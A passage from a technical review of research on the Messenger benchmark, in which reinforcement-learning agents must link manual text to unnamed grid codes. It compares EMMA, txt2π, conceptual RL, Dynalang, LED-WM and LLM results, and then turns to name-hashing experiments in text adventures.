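Hanjie and colleagues use 44 of the 1,320 possible games for training, 32 for validation (choosing which version of a trained agent to keep) and 32 for the final test. An entity that is the message or the goal in a test game never had that role in training.

An early version of their paper gives a slightly stronger rule, in which each entity has two of the three roles in training and the third only in evaluation. For the dog, the bird and the fish, the rule could work out like this:

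| | Enemy | Message | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | bird | fish | dog |
| Training | fish | dog | bird |
| Evaluation | dog | bird | fish |

The totals fit this rule. Suppose the roles held back are spread evenly, so that four entities are never the enemy in training, four are never the message and four are never the goal. Each trio then has exactly two training games. With 20 trios among the entities that combine freely and two fixed trios, that makes 44. In evaluation, any of four entities can be the enemy, any of four the message and any of four the goal, which makes 64 games, or 32 for validation and 32 for the test. (The stronger rule can't hold in stage 3, where the doubles of the message and the goal are enemies.)

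The split is meant to stop an agent from relying on memorised roles. In the example, an agent that learned in training that 4 is never dangerous would walk into the enemy in the evaluation. With a random split, memorised roles would sometimes be right by luck. Zhong and colleagues call this split adversarial because it is designed to make them wrong.

It also detects agents that use a cruder shortcut, memorising one plan for each training game. If a trio has only two training games, an agent can tell them apart by a single fact, such as whether the bird is the enemy or the goal. It could then follow the matching plan and ignore the rest of the manual, but neither plan works in the evaluation game.

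A low test score is harder to interpret than a high one, because an agent can fail out of habit even if it has grounded the words. It may have learned that "dog" means 4 and still not treat 4 as an enemy, because 4 had never been one before.

The split also doesn't prevent an agent from relying on counts, because a mapping learned by counting is as correct in the test as in training. To find out whether an agent depends on counts, researchers have to compare its results on single-combination and multi-combination games. This distinction exists only in the training set, and the program provides the two kinds as separate subsets for this comparison.

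### Why the researchers didn't adapt RTFM

Text collection was another obstacle to using RTFM, besides its long chains of reasoning and lack of synonyms. A worker describing an RTFM game would have to cover monsters, weapons, elements, modifiers, teams and changing goals, whereas a description in Messenger needs only an entity, a role and perhaps a movement. Each monster in RTFM also moves in only one way, so there would be no movements to describe and no new ones to test. The researchers also wanted to control which entities appear together, because the single-combination games depend on it.

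Zhong and colleagues estimate that a player has to follow six references within the text in RTFM and three in Messenger, the simpler game. An agent that does well in one game could therefore do poorly in the other, and winning Messenger is weak evidence that an agent can combine facts from a long document.

### A small dictionary

Messenger has only twelve entities, and their codes never change. The agent has to learn which words refer to each code, with several words per entity, and the test uses the same links. Success shows that the agent can learn such links over a long period of training. The standard test doesn't measure whether it could link a thirteenth entity to a new word after a few encounters.

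Each entity also has its own description, which usually contains everything the agent needs to know about it. Real manuals spread information about one thing over several pages and mention many things in one sentence. Stage 3 is a little closer to a real manual, because the agent has to compare descriptions with the same name.

The evidence against counting comes from an even smaller set of games. Only four of the 44 training games are single-combination games, and they involve two trios. If the program chose games evenly, these four would make up 9% of rounds. Hanjie and colleagues raised their share to 25% to give the agent enough contact with those entities, so the agent plays each of them more than three times as often as any other game. An agent could do well on them partly because of this extra practice.

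The test games also change several things at once. Most of the 64 test games that the rule allows combine entities from different groups, such as a dog with a queen, so the agent meets a new trio, new roles and new sentences. Zhang and colleagues criticized the original evaluation for not separating levels of difficulty. Their version of the game, MESSENGER-WM, tests new combinations and new attributes separately before combining them.

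## What agents learned in Messenger

The codes in Messenger rule out string matching, but an agent could still succeed by counting words or memorising roles. Hanjie and colleagues therefore compared their model, EMMA, with five other agents that differ in what they read and how they connect it to the grid. The results are good evidence that EMMA learned which names go with which codes, but they are less informative about txt2π, the model from RTFM, whose failure is easy to misread.

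### How EMMA chooses a description

EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention) replaces each entity on the grid with a summary of the text about it, then uses the new grid to choose a move.

It starts with the manual. A frozen BERT, whose weights stay fixed while the rest of the agent learns, turns each description $z$ into a series of vectors $t_1, t_2, \dots$, one per token. EMMA combines these into two vectors. The key $k_z$ is for finding the description, and the value $v_z$ holds the content to pass on:

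$$k_z = \sum_i \alpha_i W_k t_i + b_k, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(u_k \cdot t_1,\; u_k \cdot t_2, \dots)$$

$$v_z = \sum_i \beta_i W_v t_i + b_v, \qquad \beta = \mathrm{softmax}(u_v \cdot t_1,\; u_v \cdot t_2, \dots)$$

The agent learns the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $u$. The key and the value weight the tokens separately, so the key for "the dog is the goal" can consist mostly of "dog" and the value mostly of "goal".

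Each code on the grid has a learned query vector $q_e$. EMMA compares it with every key and uses the resulting weights to average the values:

$$\gamma_z = \frac{e^{\,q_e \cdot k_z/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\,q_e \cdot k_{z'}/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad x_e = \sum_z \gamma_z v_z$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. As an invented example, suppose that after training, code 4 scores 6 against the dog's description, 1 against the bird's and 0 against the fish's. The dog's description then gets 99% of the weight, so $x_4$ is almost exactly its value vector. EMMA puts $x_4$ in the cell where the 4 was.

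The player gets a learned vector of its own. EMMA then stacks the grids from the last three steps, which makes movement visible, and passes the stack $X'$ through a convolution and a small feed-forward network:

$$\pi(a \mid o, Z) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Flatten}(\mathrm{Conv}(X')))\big)$$

The attention step is the same calculation as the one with random vectors near the start, except that the query now belongs to a number. A word on the grid would match itself before any training, but $q_4$ begins as a random vector with no relation to "dog". At first $x_4$ is a mix of all three descriptions. When walking into 4 earns a reward, learning makes that move more likely, and one way to do this is to shift $q_4$ towards the key of the description that mentions the goal. In another game, the goal is a different entity and 4 has the message. Across many games, the useful descriptions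 for code 4 share the word "dog" or one of its synonyms, so $q_4$ should end up matching those words.

The code itself never reaches the part of the network that picks the move. Hanjie and colleagues present this as EMMA's key idea because it lets the agent act on roles such as "enemy" rather than identities such as "wizard". The agent could still memorise roles, since a value vector could carry "dog" along with "goal", but this is harder to learn than in a network that receives the codes directly.

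### The five other agents

- Game-ID gets no text. In its place it gets an identifier that encodes which entity has which role.
- Mean-Bag of Sentences averages the value vectors of all the descriptions. It has the whole text but no mechanism for attaching a description to an entity.
- BAM, the Bayesian Attention Module, attaches descriptions to entities by counting how often words and codes have occurred together.
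- O-Map, short for oracle map, gets the true map between descriptions and entities, as in the work of Narasimhan and colleagues.
- txt2π attends to the document with summaries of the goal and the whole grid, not with a separate query for each entity.

BAM and O-Map are the most useful comparisons because they differ from EMMA mainly in how they choose a description for each entity. If EMMA does no better than BAM, it may only be counting how often words and entities appear together. If it does as well as O-Map, a better map from entities to descriptions would help it little.

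Hanjie and colleagues give these win rates for stage 2, the full courier's task with three entities:

| Agent | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Game-ID | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Mean-Bag of Sentences | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| BAM | 69% | 41% |
| txt2π | 94% | 0.3% |
| EMMA | 95% | 85% |

O-Map, which had the true map, won 87% of the test games. EMMA had to learn its map and did almost as well, so most of its losses probably have causes other than errors in the map, such as misread role words or unfamiliar combinations of movement.

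A player that moves at random wins 2.1% of stage 2 games, and Game-ID and Mean-Bag of Sentences do not do much better, even in training. Game-ID's identifier contains the same role assignments as the manual, so Game-ID's low score means that it failed to learn the stage, not that an agent needs language.

### How far counting gets

BAM won 85% of the training games in which entities combine freely, but only 22% of the single-combination games, where its tallies can't separate the three names. It can still win some of those games, because a random pairing of three names with three codes is right one time in six, and a player with a wrong pairing sometimes wins by chance.

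The two figures also fit BAM's overall score, since a quarter of training rounds are single-combination games and $0.75 \times 85 + 0.25 \times 22 \approx 69$. The same arithmetic gives a lower limit for EMMA on single-combination games. EMMA won 95% of training games overall, so even if it won every game with freely combining entities, it must have won about 80% of the single-combination games, which counting can't explain.

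But an agent could do well on the single-combination games by memorising them, since there are only four. By the same calculation, txt2π won them at least 76% of the time in training, yet its test score shows that it hadn't learned to read the manual in a general way. A high score on these games is therefore good evidence of grounding only if the agent also does well when the roles change.

EMMA does, but the test games are easier for a counting agent than the single-combination games, because most test games mix entities from different groups. If we again assume that the roles held back for evaluation are spread evenly, 44 of the 64 possible evaluation games contain at most one member of each fixed trio, and an ideal counting agent could get the map right in all of those. It would have to guess between two pairings in 18 games and among six in the other two. On average, it would have the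 right map about 83% of the time. If it then played as well as O-Map, it would win roughly 73% of all games, plus a few in which it had the wrong map.

The estimate is rough, partly because the test uses only half of the 64 games. It suggests that EMMA's 85% is higher than even very good counting would achieve, but by a much smaller margin than BAM's 41% implies. It isn't clear why BAM falls so far short of the ideal. One possible reason is that it had the wrong map in many of its training rounds, so it was also learning to act on the wrong descriptions.

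An agent that memorised the four single-combination games and counted everything else could match EMMA's training score, but it would probably not reach 85% on the test. Hanjie and colleagues also plotted EMMA's attention weights and found that it maps each description to the entity it describes. Unlike the attention patterns in RTFM, these can't come from matching strings, so the agent must have learned the link.

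How well EMMA generalizes may depend on how it learns the game. Peng and colleagues trained it from scratch on stage 2 and got 96% on training games but only 45% on test games, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Hanjie and colleagues started their agents on stage 1, where there is little to learn except the links between words and codes. This could explain the difference, though Peng and colleagues did not test it.

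### Why txt2π won almost nothing

The model txt2π won 94% of Messenger's training games without the shared words it had in RTFM, so their absence alone doesn't explain its 0.3%.

txt2π must have used the manual to do this. If each trio has two training games, an agent without the text would have to guess between them and would win about half the time. The simplest possibility is that txt2π used the text only to choose between memorised plans.

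This also explains how it could do worse than random moves. In the earlier example, either the fish or the dog has the message in training, but in the test game the bird has it, the fish is the goal and the dog is the enemy. An agent that has memorised the training roles goes to the fish or the dog for the message. It then loses, because it has reached the goal without the message or met the enemy. A player that moves at random will sometimes reach the bird first.

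Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern in *SILG*, with a model built from the same kind of layers as txt2π. It did well on RTFM but won 0% of Messenger's stage 1 test games, where random choices would win a third of the time. To score zero, the model must have been avoiding the right entity. Memorised roles would explain this, because the right entity never had that role in training. Zhong and colleagues also conclude that the model quickly overfits to assumptions about which entity has which role.

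Game-ID is perhaps the clearest evidence that this can happen without any difficulty in reading. In stage 1 it won 89% of training games but only 18% of test games. It had no words to connect with anything, and its identifier specified the roles correctly in both training and test games. But it had learned from only 44 assignments of roles, and it failed on new ones.

Messenger differs from RTFM in more than vocabulary. RTFM has far too many sets of rules to memorise, while Messenger has only 44 training games. Peng and colleagues point out that RTFM's test games come from the same distribution as its training games, unlike Messenger's. Messenger's manuals also vary much more in wording than RTFM's templates.

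Any of these differences could have hurt txt2π. The small number of training games seems the most important, since it makes memorising possible. The collapse therefore doesn't measure how much txt2π depended on shared words in RTFM.

The lack of shared words may still have contributed indirectly. If Messenger's grid contained the word "dog", matching it to the manual would be an easy strategy that worked in all 44 games, and the model might have found it before it memorised anything. Training txt2π on Messenger with the names printed on the grid and everything else unchanged would test this. If it then did well on the test games instead of scoring near zero again, the missing words would be part of the explanation.

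Zhong and colleagues changed the model while keeping the codes. The model stopped overfitting when they replaced each entity's representation with attention over the text, as EMMA does. Adding a frozen language model also improved generalization. With all their additions, including a memory and a view centered on the player, the model won 31% of stage 1 test games. It learned very slowly and fell far short of EMMA's 85%, but the new design recovered part of the loss without restoring any shared words.

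The same attention made the model worse at most of the other games in the collection. It represents each entity using only text, which hurts performance when the text leaves something out. Messenger suits EMMA unusually well because its manuals describe every entity separately.

### New names for familiar entities

Hanjie and colleagues also tested held-out synonyms, names for the twelve entities that never appeared in the training manuals. On stage 2 test games with these names, EMMA won 75% and BAM won 8.5%. BAM has no tally for these names, so it has to choose an entity using the rest of the sentence, which is nearly the same for every entity.

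EMMA lost only 10 points. If "hound" were one of the new names, BERT would give it a vector close to that of "dog", so its key would be close to the keys that $q_4$ had learned to match. EMMA learned from playing that 4 goes with words like "dog". BERT had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text that "hound" is such a word, and since BERT's weights are frozen, playing Messenger can't have added to that knowledge.

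The experiment by Hill and colleagues, in which BERT raised an agent's accuracy on synonyms from chance level to 77%, supports the same conclusion. They also kept BERT frozen, because they expected the many updates of reinforcement learning to overfit it to their narrow set of instructions otherwise. When they added a learned attention layer on top, accuracy on synonyms fell to 70%. In a harder task, where the agent had to put one object on another, they replaced both nouns in the instruction, so that "Put a mug on the tray" became "Put a cup on the box". The agent with BERT succeeded 57% of the time and the one with random vectors 15%, compared with a chance level of 17%.

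The synonym test rules out that EMMA had memorised a list of names for each code, and it suggests that the agent would cope with a manual by a new writer. But it can't show that EMMA would work out what a nonsense word refers to.

Nonce words would test this, and they would also check whether EMMA succeeds by a crude form of elimination, which the softmax allows. Suppose the manual mentions a bird, a fish and a "melk", and code 4 scores −3 against each of the two familiar names and 0 against the unknown one (again, invented numbers). The unknown description then gets 91% of the weight, although nothing about "melk" suggests a dog. If EMMA did nearly as well with nonce words as with synonyms, it would not be relying on the synonyms' meaning. Replacing every name in the manual at once would prevent this kind of elimination.

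### Two dogs with the same code

In stage 3, EMMA won 10% of test games, O-Map won 80%, and an agent moving at random won 1.6%. O-Map's score is 7 points lower than in stage 2, so the extra entities and longer manuals don't make the game much harder for an agent that has the right map.

EMMA had largely learned the names by stage 2, so what it lacks is probably something else. In stage 3 every name appears in two descriptions, so the agent also has to use movement to tell the two descriptions apart.

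EMMA's design makes this difficult. The query depends only on the code, so two dogs with code 4 have the same query, the same attention weights and the same vector $x_4$. If both descriptions mention a dog, that vector will be roughly the average of the two. Suppose each value vector is simply the sum of a part for the role and a part for the movement. When the approaching dog is the goal and the fleeing dog is the enemy, the average is

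$$x_4 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v_{\text{approaching}} + v_{\text{goal}} + v_{\text{fleeing}} + v_{\text{enemy}}\big)$$

If the roles are swapped, the average is exactly the same. The later layers can detect from the last three grids which dog is approaching, but averaging has already removed the information about which dog to avoid. EMMA could keep this information only by learning value vectors that represent combinations, such as "approaching goal", differently from the sum of their parts.

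Peng and colleagues report that EMMA also did badly in training, winning 19% of stage 3 games. Its low test score therefore mainly reflects a failure to learn the stage rather than a failure to generalize.

An agent that keeps losing also gets less practice at delivering messages, so the 70-point gap between EMMA and O-Map doesn't measure only how well EMMA understands descriptions of movement. A cleaner test would give each double its own code and name and leave the rest of stage 3 unchanged. If EMMA then came close to O-Map, that would show that the shared names were the problem.

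### The human scores

People won 98% of games in stage 1, 98% in stage 2 and 84% in stage 3. The two-letter labels in Hanjie and colleagues' interface gave people lexical overlap that the agents did not have, so these win rates are not a fair standard for agents.

Two letters are enough to identify each of the twelve entities, including the ship (SH), the scientist (SC) and the sword (SW). Someone who read about a "mongrel" still had to connect it with "DO", for dog, but this is trivial for anyone who knows English. Zhong and colleagues gave similar help when they collected human games for *SILG*. A key on the screen showed which symbol stood for which entity, and their player won every stage 1 game, in an average of 2.2 steps.

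O-Map is the agent most comparable to human players because it also starts out knowing how the text links to the game world. It won 87% of test games in stage 2 and 80% in stage 3, so people were well ahead in stage 2 and only slightly ahead in stage 3. Comparing people with EMMA confuses skill at the game with the advantage of knowing the symbols. For a fair human baseline, researchers would show players the same arbitrary numbers that the agents see and record how many rounds the players needed to work out what each number stood for.

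## Later agents in worlds without shared words

Later agents have improved on EMMA in two of Messenger's three stages. One wins every test game in stage 1, the stage that depends most directly on linking words to codes. It also wins about a third of games in stage 3, where EMMA won 10%. In stage 2, the two strongest later agents won 76% and 52% of games, fewer than EMMA's 85%. Some of the gains seem to reflect better grounding, but others come from preventing agents from memorising roles.

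### Improvements that helped in one game

In *SILG*, Zhong and colleagues trained one model design separately on five games: RTFM, Messenger, a version of the dungeon game NetHack, the text-based household tasks of ALFWorld, and a version of Touchdown, in which the agent follows directions through Google Street View. They reduced each Street View panorama to a grid of numbered categories, such as road or car. They then added four improvements that had worked elsewhere: a memory of earlier steps, a view centered on the player, EMMA's attention, and BERT.

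Only the memory clearly helped in more than one game. Besides its gain on RTFM, it raised the success rate on Touchdown from 9.7% to 14.9% and on new ALFWorld instructions from 21.0% to 23.6%. The centered view raised performance on NetHack from 23.8% to 25.4%, which is within the variation between runs. EMMA's attention and BERT improved generalization only in Messenger, the one game where the memory did not improve it.

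This is partly to be expected from the games. RTFM and ALFWorld show the agent the names of things as words, and NetHack's text averages only nine words, so an agent has little reason to learn links between names and codes. Touchdown fits this explanation less well, because its categories are also numbers and its directions are long, yet BERT didn't help there. Zhong and colleagues list linking references to entities they share no words with among the hardest remaining problems.

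### Summaries that don't reveal the entity

EMMA's summary of the text about an entity can still include the entity's name, and with it a memorised role. Peng and colleagues penalize this directly. They call their method conceptual reinforcement learning, and its penalty is an estimate of the mutual information between an entity $e$ and its summary $c$:

$$I(e;c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(e,c)}{p(e)\,p(c)}\right]$$

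This measures how much the summary reveals about which entity it came from. It is zero if the two are independent.

In the example of the dog, the bird and the fish, suppose there are two training games and each entity has two of the three roles across them. If a summary contains only the role, "enemy" still rules out the dog, which is never the enemy in training. The mutual information is then $\log_2 3 - 1$, or about 0.58 bits. If the summary also contains the name, it identifies the entity, and the mutual information rises to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to drop the name, while the game's rewards give it a reason to keep the role. The penalty can't be too heavy, because even the ideal summary incurs some of it.

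A second network estimates the mutual information by predicting summaries from entities. The penalty grows as this network assigns a higher likelihood to an entity's own summary relative to other entities' summaries. Another penalty limits how much of the text reaches the summary, to keep out irrelevant wording.

Peng and colleagues trained their agent on each stage from scratch. In stage 2 it won 98% of training games and 76% of test games, while EMMA, trained the same way, won 45% of test games. When they removed both penalties, the agent did about as well as earlier ones, so its extra layers of attention don't explain the gain.

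Because the penalties contain no information about which word goes with which code, the improvement suggests that much of EMMA's loss in this experiment came from memorised roles rather than from a failure to link words to codes. But 76% is lower than the 85% EMMA reached when it started on stage 1. A natural next step would be to combine the penalties with a start on stage 1.

### Learning by predicting the game

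Rewards in Messenger are rare, and the agent can learn little from them about what went wrong. Predicting the next grid lets it learn from every step. If the manual describes a fleeing dog, an agent that links "dog" to code 4 will predict the 4's movement better than one that doesn't.

In *Improving Policy Learning via Language Dynamics Distillation*, Zhong, Mu and colleagues (2022) first trained a network to predict the next observation in recordings of expert play that didn't include the expert's moves. They then trained it with rewards while keeping its internal representations close to the earlier ones. This method performed best of those they compared on all five games, including Messenger's stage 2, where the network was EMMA. They tested the contribution of language separately only in NetHack and Touchdown, so it isn't clear how much of the gain in Messenger came from better links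 between words and codes.

Zhang and colleagues made prediction itself the test. Their benchmark, MESSENGER-WM, evaluates world models, which predict the next grid, the reward and whether the game ends. The models learn from about 101,000 recorded rounds of 1,536 games. Scripted players produced the recordings by trying to win, fetching the message, avoiding danger, walking into the enemy or moving at random. There are three tests:

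- NewCombo has trios that never appeared together in training, but each entity keeps a role and movement that it had there.
- NewAttr has familiar trios, but each entity has a new role, a new movement or both.
- NewAll has new trios and new attributes.

A model can do fairly well on NewCombo from memorised roles, so the other two are better tests of reading. Zhang and colleagues compared a model without text, a standard Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that could attend to any part of the manual, and EMMA-LWM, a Transformer with EMMA's attention. Another model received the correct entity and attributes for each description. These are the results on NewAll:

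| World model | Prediction error | Precision on rewards | Score of a player trained in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.21 |
| Standard Transformer | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| EMMA-LWM | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Correct descriptions supplied | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The second column of figures shows the share of the model's predicted rewards that were right. The last column shows players' scores in the real game, where a perfect score is 1.5, after they had practised only inside the world model with an expert suggesting moves.

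Zhang and colleagues call the standard Transformer's gain over the model without text marginal. That is fair for prediction error, where the standard Transformer closed about 40% of the gap between the model without text and the model with correct descriptions, while EMMA-LWM closed about 85%. But it seems too harsh for rewards, where the standard Transformer's precision was more than three times that of the model without text.

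Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Some runs of the standard Transformer did as well as EMMA-LWM, and others did as badly as the model without text. So a Transformer can learn the links without a special attention mechanism, but not reliably. EMMA-LWM wasn't entirely robust either, since it generalized well only after Zhang and colleagues changed the default way of setting its initial weights.

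EMMA-LWM, which reads the text, predicted better after seeing one step of a game than the model without text did after seeing a third of it. But these experiments don't show whether the model learned what the words refer to or only counted which words and entities appear together, because Zhang and colleagues give no separate results for entities that always appear together in training.

### High training scores without entity attention

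*Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dynalang, an agent that also learns by prediction but has no mechanism for matching entities to sentences. Dynalang reads the manual one token at a time before the round begins and stores what it has read in a single internal state. Its world model then predicts future observations and rewards, and the agent practises inside it.

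In training, Dynalang outperformed EMMA and made real progress on stage 3. On stage 1, it also beat several versions of itself that used attention to combine the text with an image of the grid. These results are limited evidence against entity attention because they all come from training games, and the comparison with EMMA used two runs.

Nguyen and Lee reran the published Dynalang program and tested it on new games. It won about 3%, 4% and 3% of games in the three stages. (Their table of percentages lists 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03, which are presumably fractions.) They suggest Dynalang failed because it has no explicit way to link language to each entity.

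As with txt2π, memorised roles explain the result at least as well. The 3% win rate in stage 1 is far below the third of games that random choices would win. Dynalang may have learned which words go with which codes but still acted on the roles from training.

### Adding movement to the query

Nguyen and Lee's own agent, LED-WM, dates from November 2025 and appears to be the latest published result on Messenger. It combines a world model like Dynalang's with attention like EMMA's. The main change to the attention is that an entity's query depends on how the entity has moved as well as on its code.

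At each step, the agent computes

$$D_i^t = \frac{p_i^t - p_a^t}{\lVert p_i^t - p_a^t\rVert} \cdot \frac{p_i^t - p_i^{t-1}}{\lVert p_i^t - p_i^{t-1}\rVert}$$

where $p_i^t$ is the position of entity $i$ at time $t$ and $p_a^t$ is the position of the player. The first factor is the direction from the player to the entity, and the second is the direction in which the entity just moved. If a dog is above the player and moves up, the product is 1. If it moves down, towards the player, the product is −1. A small network turns the history of these values, together with the vector for the entity's code, into the query:

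$$q_i = \mathrm{MLP}([b_i;\, D_i])$$

Here $b_i$ is the vector for the code. In LED-WM, unlike in EMMA, an approaching dog and a fleeing dog have different queries, so each can match its own description.

These are the win rates on test games, with O-Map, the agent that starts with the correct map, for comparison:

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, starting on easier stages | 85% | 85% | 10% |
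| Conceptual reinforcement learning | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| Dynalang, rerun | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 51.6% | 35.0% |
| O-Map | 97% | 87% | 80% |

LED-WM's 100% win rate on stage 1 is strong evidence of grounding. Under the assumptions used earlier for EMMA, an ideal counting agent would win about 89% of these games. Nothing moves in stage 1, so LED-WM must have used rewards to learn the links that counting can't determine.

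### Why stage 2 went badly

In stage 2, LED-WM won 51.6% of the standard test games but 96.6% in the version that keeps the training mixture of movements. Nguyen and Lee suggest that the single mixture of movements in training and the fixed links between entities and roles are to blame. The fixed links can't explain the gap, since the roles are just as new in the version with familiar movements.

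The movement history may be part of the problem, because each movement in training belongs to exactly one entity. The agent can match "the fleeing plane" to whatever is fleeing and ignore the word "plane". This is a form of grounding, but it fails when two entities move in the same way.

A rough calculation shows that the size of the drop is plausible. Three entities can have 27 combinations of movements. In 6 of these, all three entities move differently, and matching by movement always gives the right map. In 18, two entities move alike, and a guess between them is right half the time. In the other 3, all three move alike, and a guess is right one time in six. If all the combinations were equally common, the agent would have the right map in about 57% of games.

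The similarity to 51.6% could be a coincidence. The agent had never faced two chasers at once, so it may instead have had trouble avoiding them. Removing the movement history from the query and repeating both tests would help distinguish these explanations, but Nguyen and Lee don't report doing this.

The results on MESSENGER-WM fit the movement explanation. Its training games can contain two entities that move alike, so an agent can't rely on movement alone even in training. LED-WM scored 1.31 on NewCombo, 1.15 on NewAttr and 1.16 on NewAll, out of 1.5. The best scores with EMMA-LWM were 1.18, 0.96 and 0.62. (The training differed a lot, however. LED-WM played the real training games for 10 million steps, while the players that used EMMA-LWM practised only inside the world model, with help from an expert.)

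### What still fails in stage 3

LED-WM's 35% in stage 3 is only slightly better than the 32% of Peng and colleagues, whose queries include no movement history. So adding movement to the query may not account for much of the improvement over EMMA.

LED-WM's average score was −0.11. A win is worth 1.5 points, so the games it didn't win must have averaged about −1. Picking up the message earns 0.5, so in most of those games the agent must have failed before picking it up. When it did pick up the message, it usually delivered it.

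One reason may be that the agent has seen little movement early in a round. The history starts out filled with −1, which is also the value for an entity heading straight for the player, so every entity looks like a chaser before anything has moved. An agent that chooses between two identical dogs too soon is partly guessing.

Nguyen and Lee also let the agent practise on each test game inside its world model when its predicted score was low. This raised the stage 3 average to −0.01, but the scores varied too much between runs to show a reliable gain.

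### Errors in the comparison table

Nguyen and Lee compare LED-WM with a version of EMMA trained first on easier stages, and list EMMA's win rates in stages 1 to 3 as 88%, 95% and 22%. These figures exactly match Hanjie and colleagues' training results, including the standard deviations. Their test results were 85%, 85% and 10%. The mistake makes LED-WM look worse against EMMA, most of all in stage 3, where its lead should be 25 points, not 13. EMMA still wins stage 2 by a wide margin with the correct figures.

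Another row lists EMMA without easier stages at 85%, 45% and 10%. Nguyen and Lee credit these figures to Zhang and colleagues, but the figures match the table of Peng and colleagues. Peng and colleagues probably copied the first and last figures from the original test results, which again match down to the standard deviations. Copying makes no difference for stage 1, which has no easier stage before it. But the 10% in stage 3 comes from an agent that had already trained on stages 1 and 2, and only the 45% seems to be a new measurement of EMMA trained from scratch.

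The episode lengths also differ, so even the corrected figures aren't precisely comparable. LED-WM's episodes had 32 steps in stages 2 and 3, whereas EMMA's had 64 and 128 in training.

### One sentence for each entity

Every agent with a good test score in Messenger uses some form of attention from entities to text, but no experiment shows that LED-WM's success depends on it. Nguyen and Lee also removed the part of the world model that reconstructs observations, which they found hurt generalization, and changed the loss and how the agent replays past games. Any of these changes could account for part of the difference from Dynalang.

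The better evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared Transformers with and without entity attention on the same data. Entity attention made good results much more reliable, although some runs without it also produced good results.

Attention's task in Messenger is also easy, because it only has to choose a sentence for each entity. A real manual might contain "The dog guards the thief, who has the message." LED-WM represents a whole sentence with one vector, so if the dog and the thief both attend to this sentence, they receive the same content. The network would later have to determine which of them has the message, but it would no longer have the codes needed to do so.

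Missing descriptions also cause problems. The attention weights must add up to 1, so an entity without a description still receives text about something else. In the original experiments, EMMA won only 33% of stage 2 test games when one description was missing.

So entity attention seems to be a useful shortcut for the designer rather than a general requirement for grounding. The designer builds in the assumption that each entity has its own passage of text, and the agent learns which passage. Testing the agents on manuals that describe two entities in one sentence, or spread one entity's description over several, would show how much they depend on this assumption.

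### Large language models that receive the names

In *SmartPlay*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested large language models on Messenger without training them on the game. They replaced the grid with a text list of objects and directions, such as "to your south-east". They also added the rules to the manual, along with advice to identify the goal objects first.

One version of GPT-4 scored 87% of the human baseline in stage 1 and 97% in stage 2, and another scored 90% and 93%. OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 scored 62% and 46%, and the open model Llama-2-13b scored 12% and 13%.

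These scores don't show that GPT-4 solved the problem EMMA faced. Wu and colleagues describe the task as relating entities to their "reference synonyms in the manual", so the list apparently named the entities in words. A model that reads "airplane" in the list and "jet" in the manual can match them using only its knowledge of English. GPT-4 also saw just two steps of history, which would give it little chance to learn what a code meant from the results of its moves.

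Zhang and colleagues were more explicit about supplying the map. In one of their world models, ChatGPT decided which entity each description referred to, using a list of all twelve names with their codes. It identified all three entities correctly in 86% to 93% of games, depending on the set. Even with this help, the world model did worse than EMMA-LWM, which had to learn the codes. On NewAll, its precision on rewards was 0.25, against 0.70 for EMMA-LWM. Zhang and colleagues blame ChatGPT's mistakes and the way the world model learned to pick out only the attributes, while EMMA-LWM learned to find names and attributes together.

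Both experiments used models from 2023, and current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes with synonyms. But a higher score in the same set-up wouldn't show whether a model can link text to disjoint symbols. To test that, the model would have to see only the codes and keep a record of many rounds, so it could work out from its wins and losses that 4 stands for the dog.

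## Games and planning problems with every name replaced

When a language model plays a game whose objects have ordinary English names, its score may reflect what it learned about those names in training. To remove this advantage, researchers have replaced the names in adventure games and planning problems. "Pick up" might become "attack", "is on top of" might become "craves", and a whole room description might become a number.

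Most of these tests rename things consistently, like the earlier change from "wizard" to "zorp", so they remove the familiar meaning but still let an agent match strings.

### Adventure games in code

In a text adventure such as Zork I, the player reads a description of a place, types a command such as "move rug", and reads what happens next. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) asked how much trained agents depend on the meaning of these texts. They used twelve games and a standard agent, DRRN, which turns the description and each possible command into vectors and estimates how many points the command will eventually bring.

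They then trained the agent with hash codes in place of all the text. A hash function $h$ turns a text $x$ into a number unrelated to its content, and a generator $G$ turns that number into a random vector:

$$\hat{f}(x) = G(h(x))$$

In one example, the living room of Zork I becomes 0x6fc and "move rug" becomes 0x3a04. The same text always gets the same code, but changing one word gives an unrelated code.

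Replacing each whole text with a single code removes more information than renaming each word would. The description of the living room and the command both mention a rug, but the agent can't tell from the codes that the two texts share a word. It can't use meaning or word matching, so it can only recognize texts it has seen before.

These are the average results, as a share of the maximum score in each game:

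| Agent receives | Final score | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Hash codes | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Name of the location, plus commands in English | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The hashed agent did worse than the text agent in only one game, Zork I, where it scored 35.5 points against 39.4. Most of its lead in average score comes from Pentari, where it scored 51.9 out of 70 and the text agent scored 26.5. Without Pentari, both averages are about 0.20. So the codes probably didn't help much, but losing all the language did no visible harm.

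Cutting the description down to the location's name hurt performance more. The living room has the same name before and after the player moves the rug, so the agent can't tell the two situations apart. It apparently needed the text to identify the current state of the game, but hardly needed to know what the text meant.

### Learning a game without reading it

The agent played each game repeatedly for 100,000 steps, and its final score was its average over the last 100 rounds of training. There was no separate test on a new game, so the agent could do well by memorizing which command earns points after each description.

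The standard learning rule needs no language to do this. It moves the estimated value $Q$ of a command $a$ after an observation $o$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a')$$

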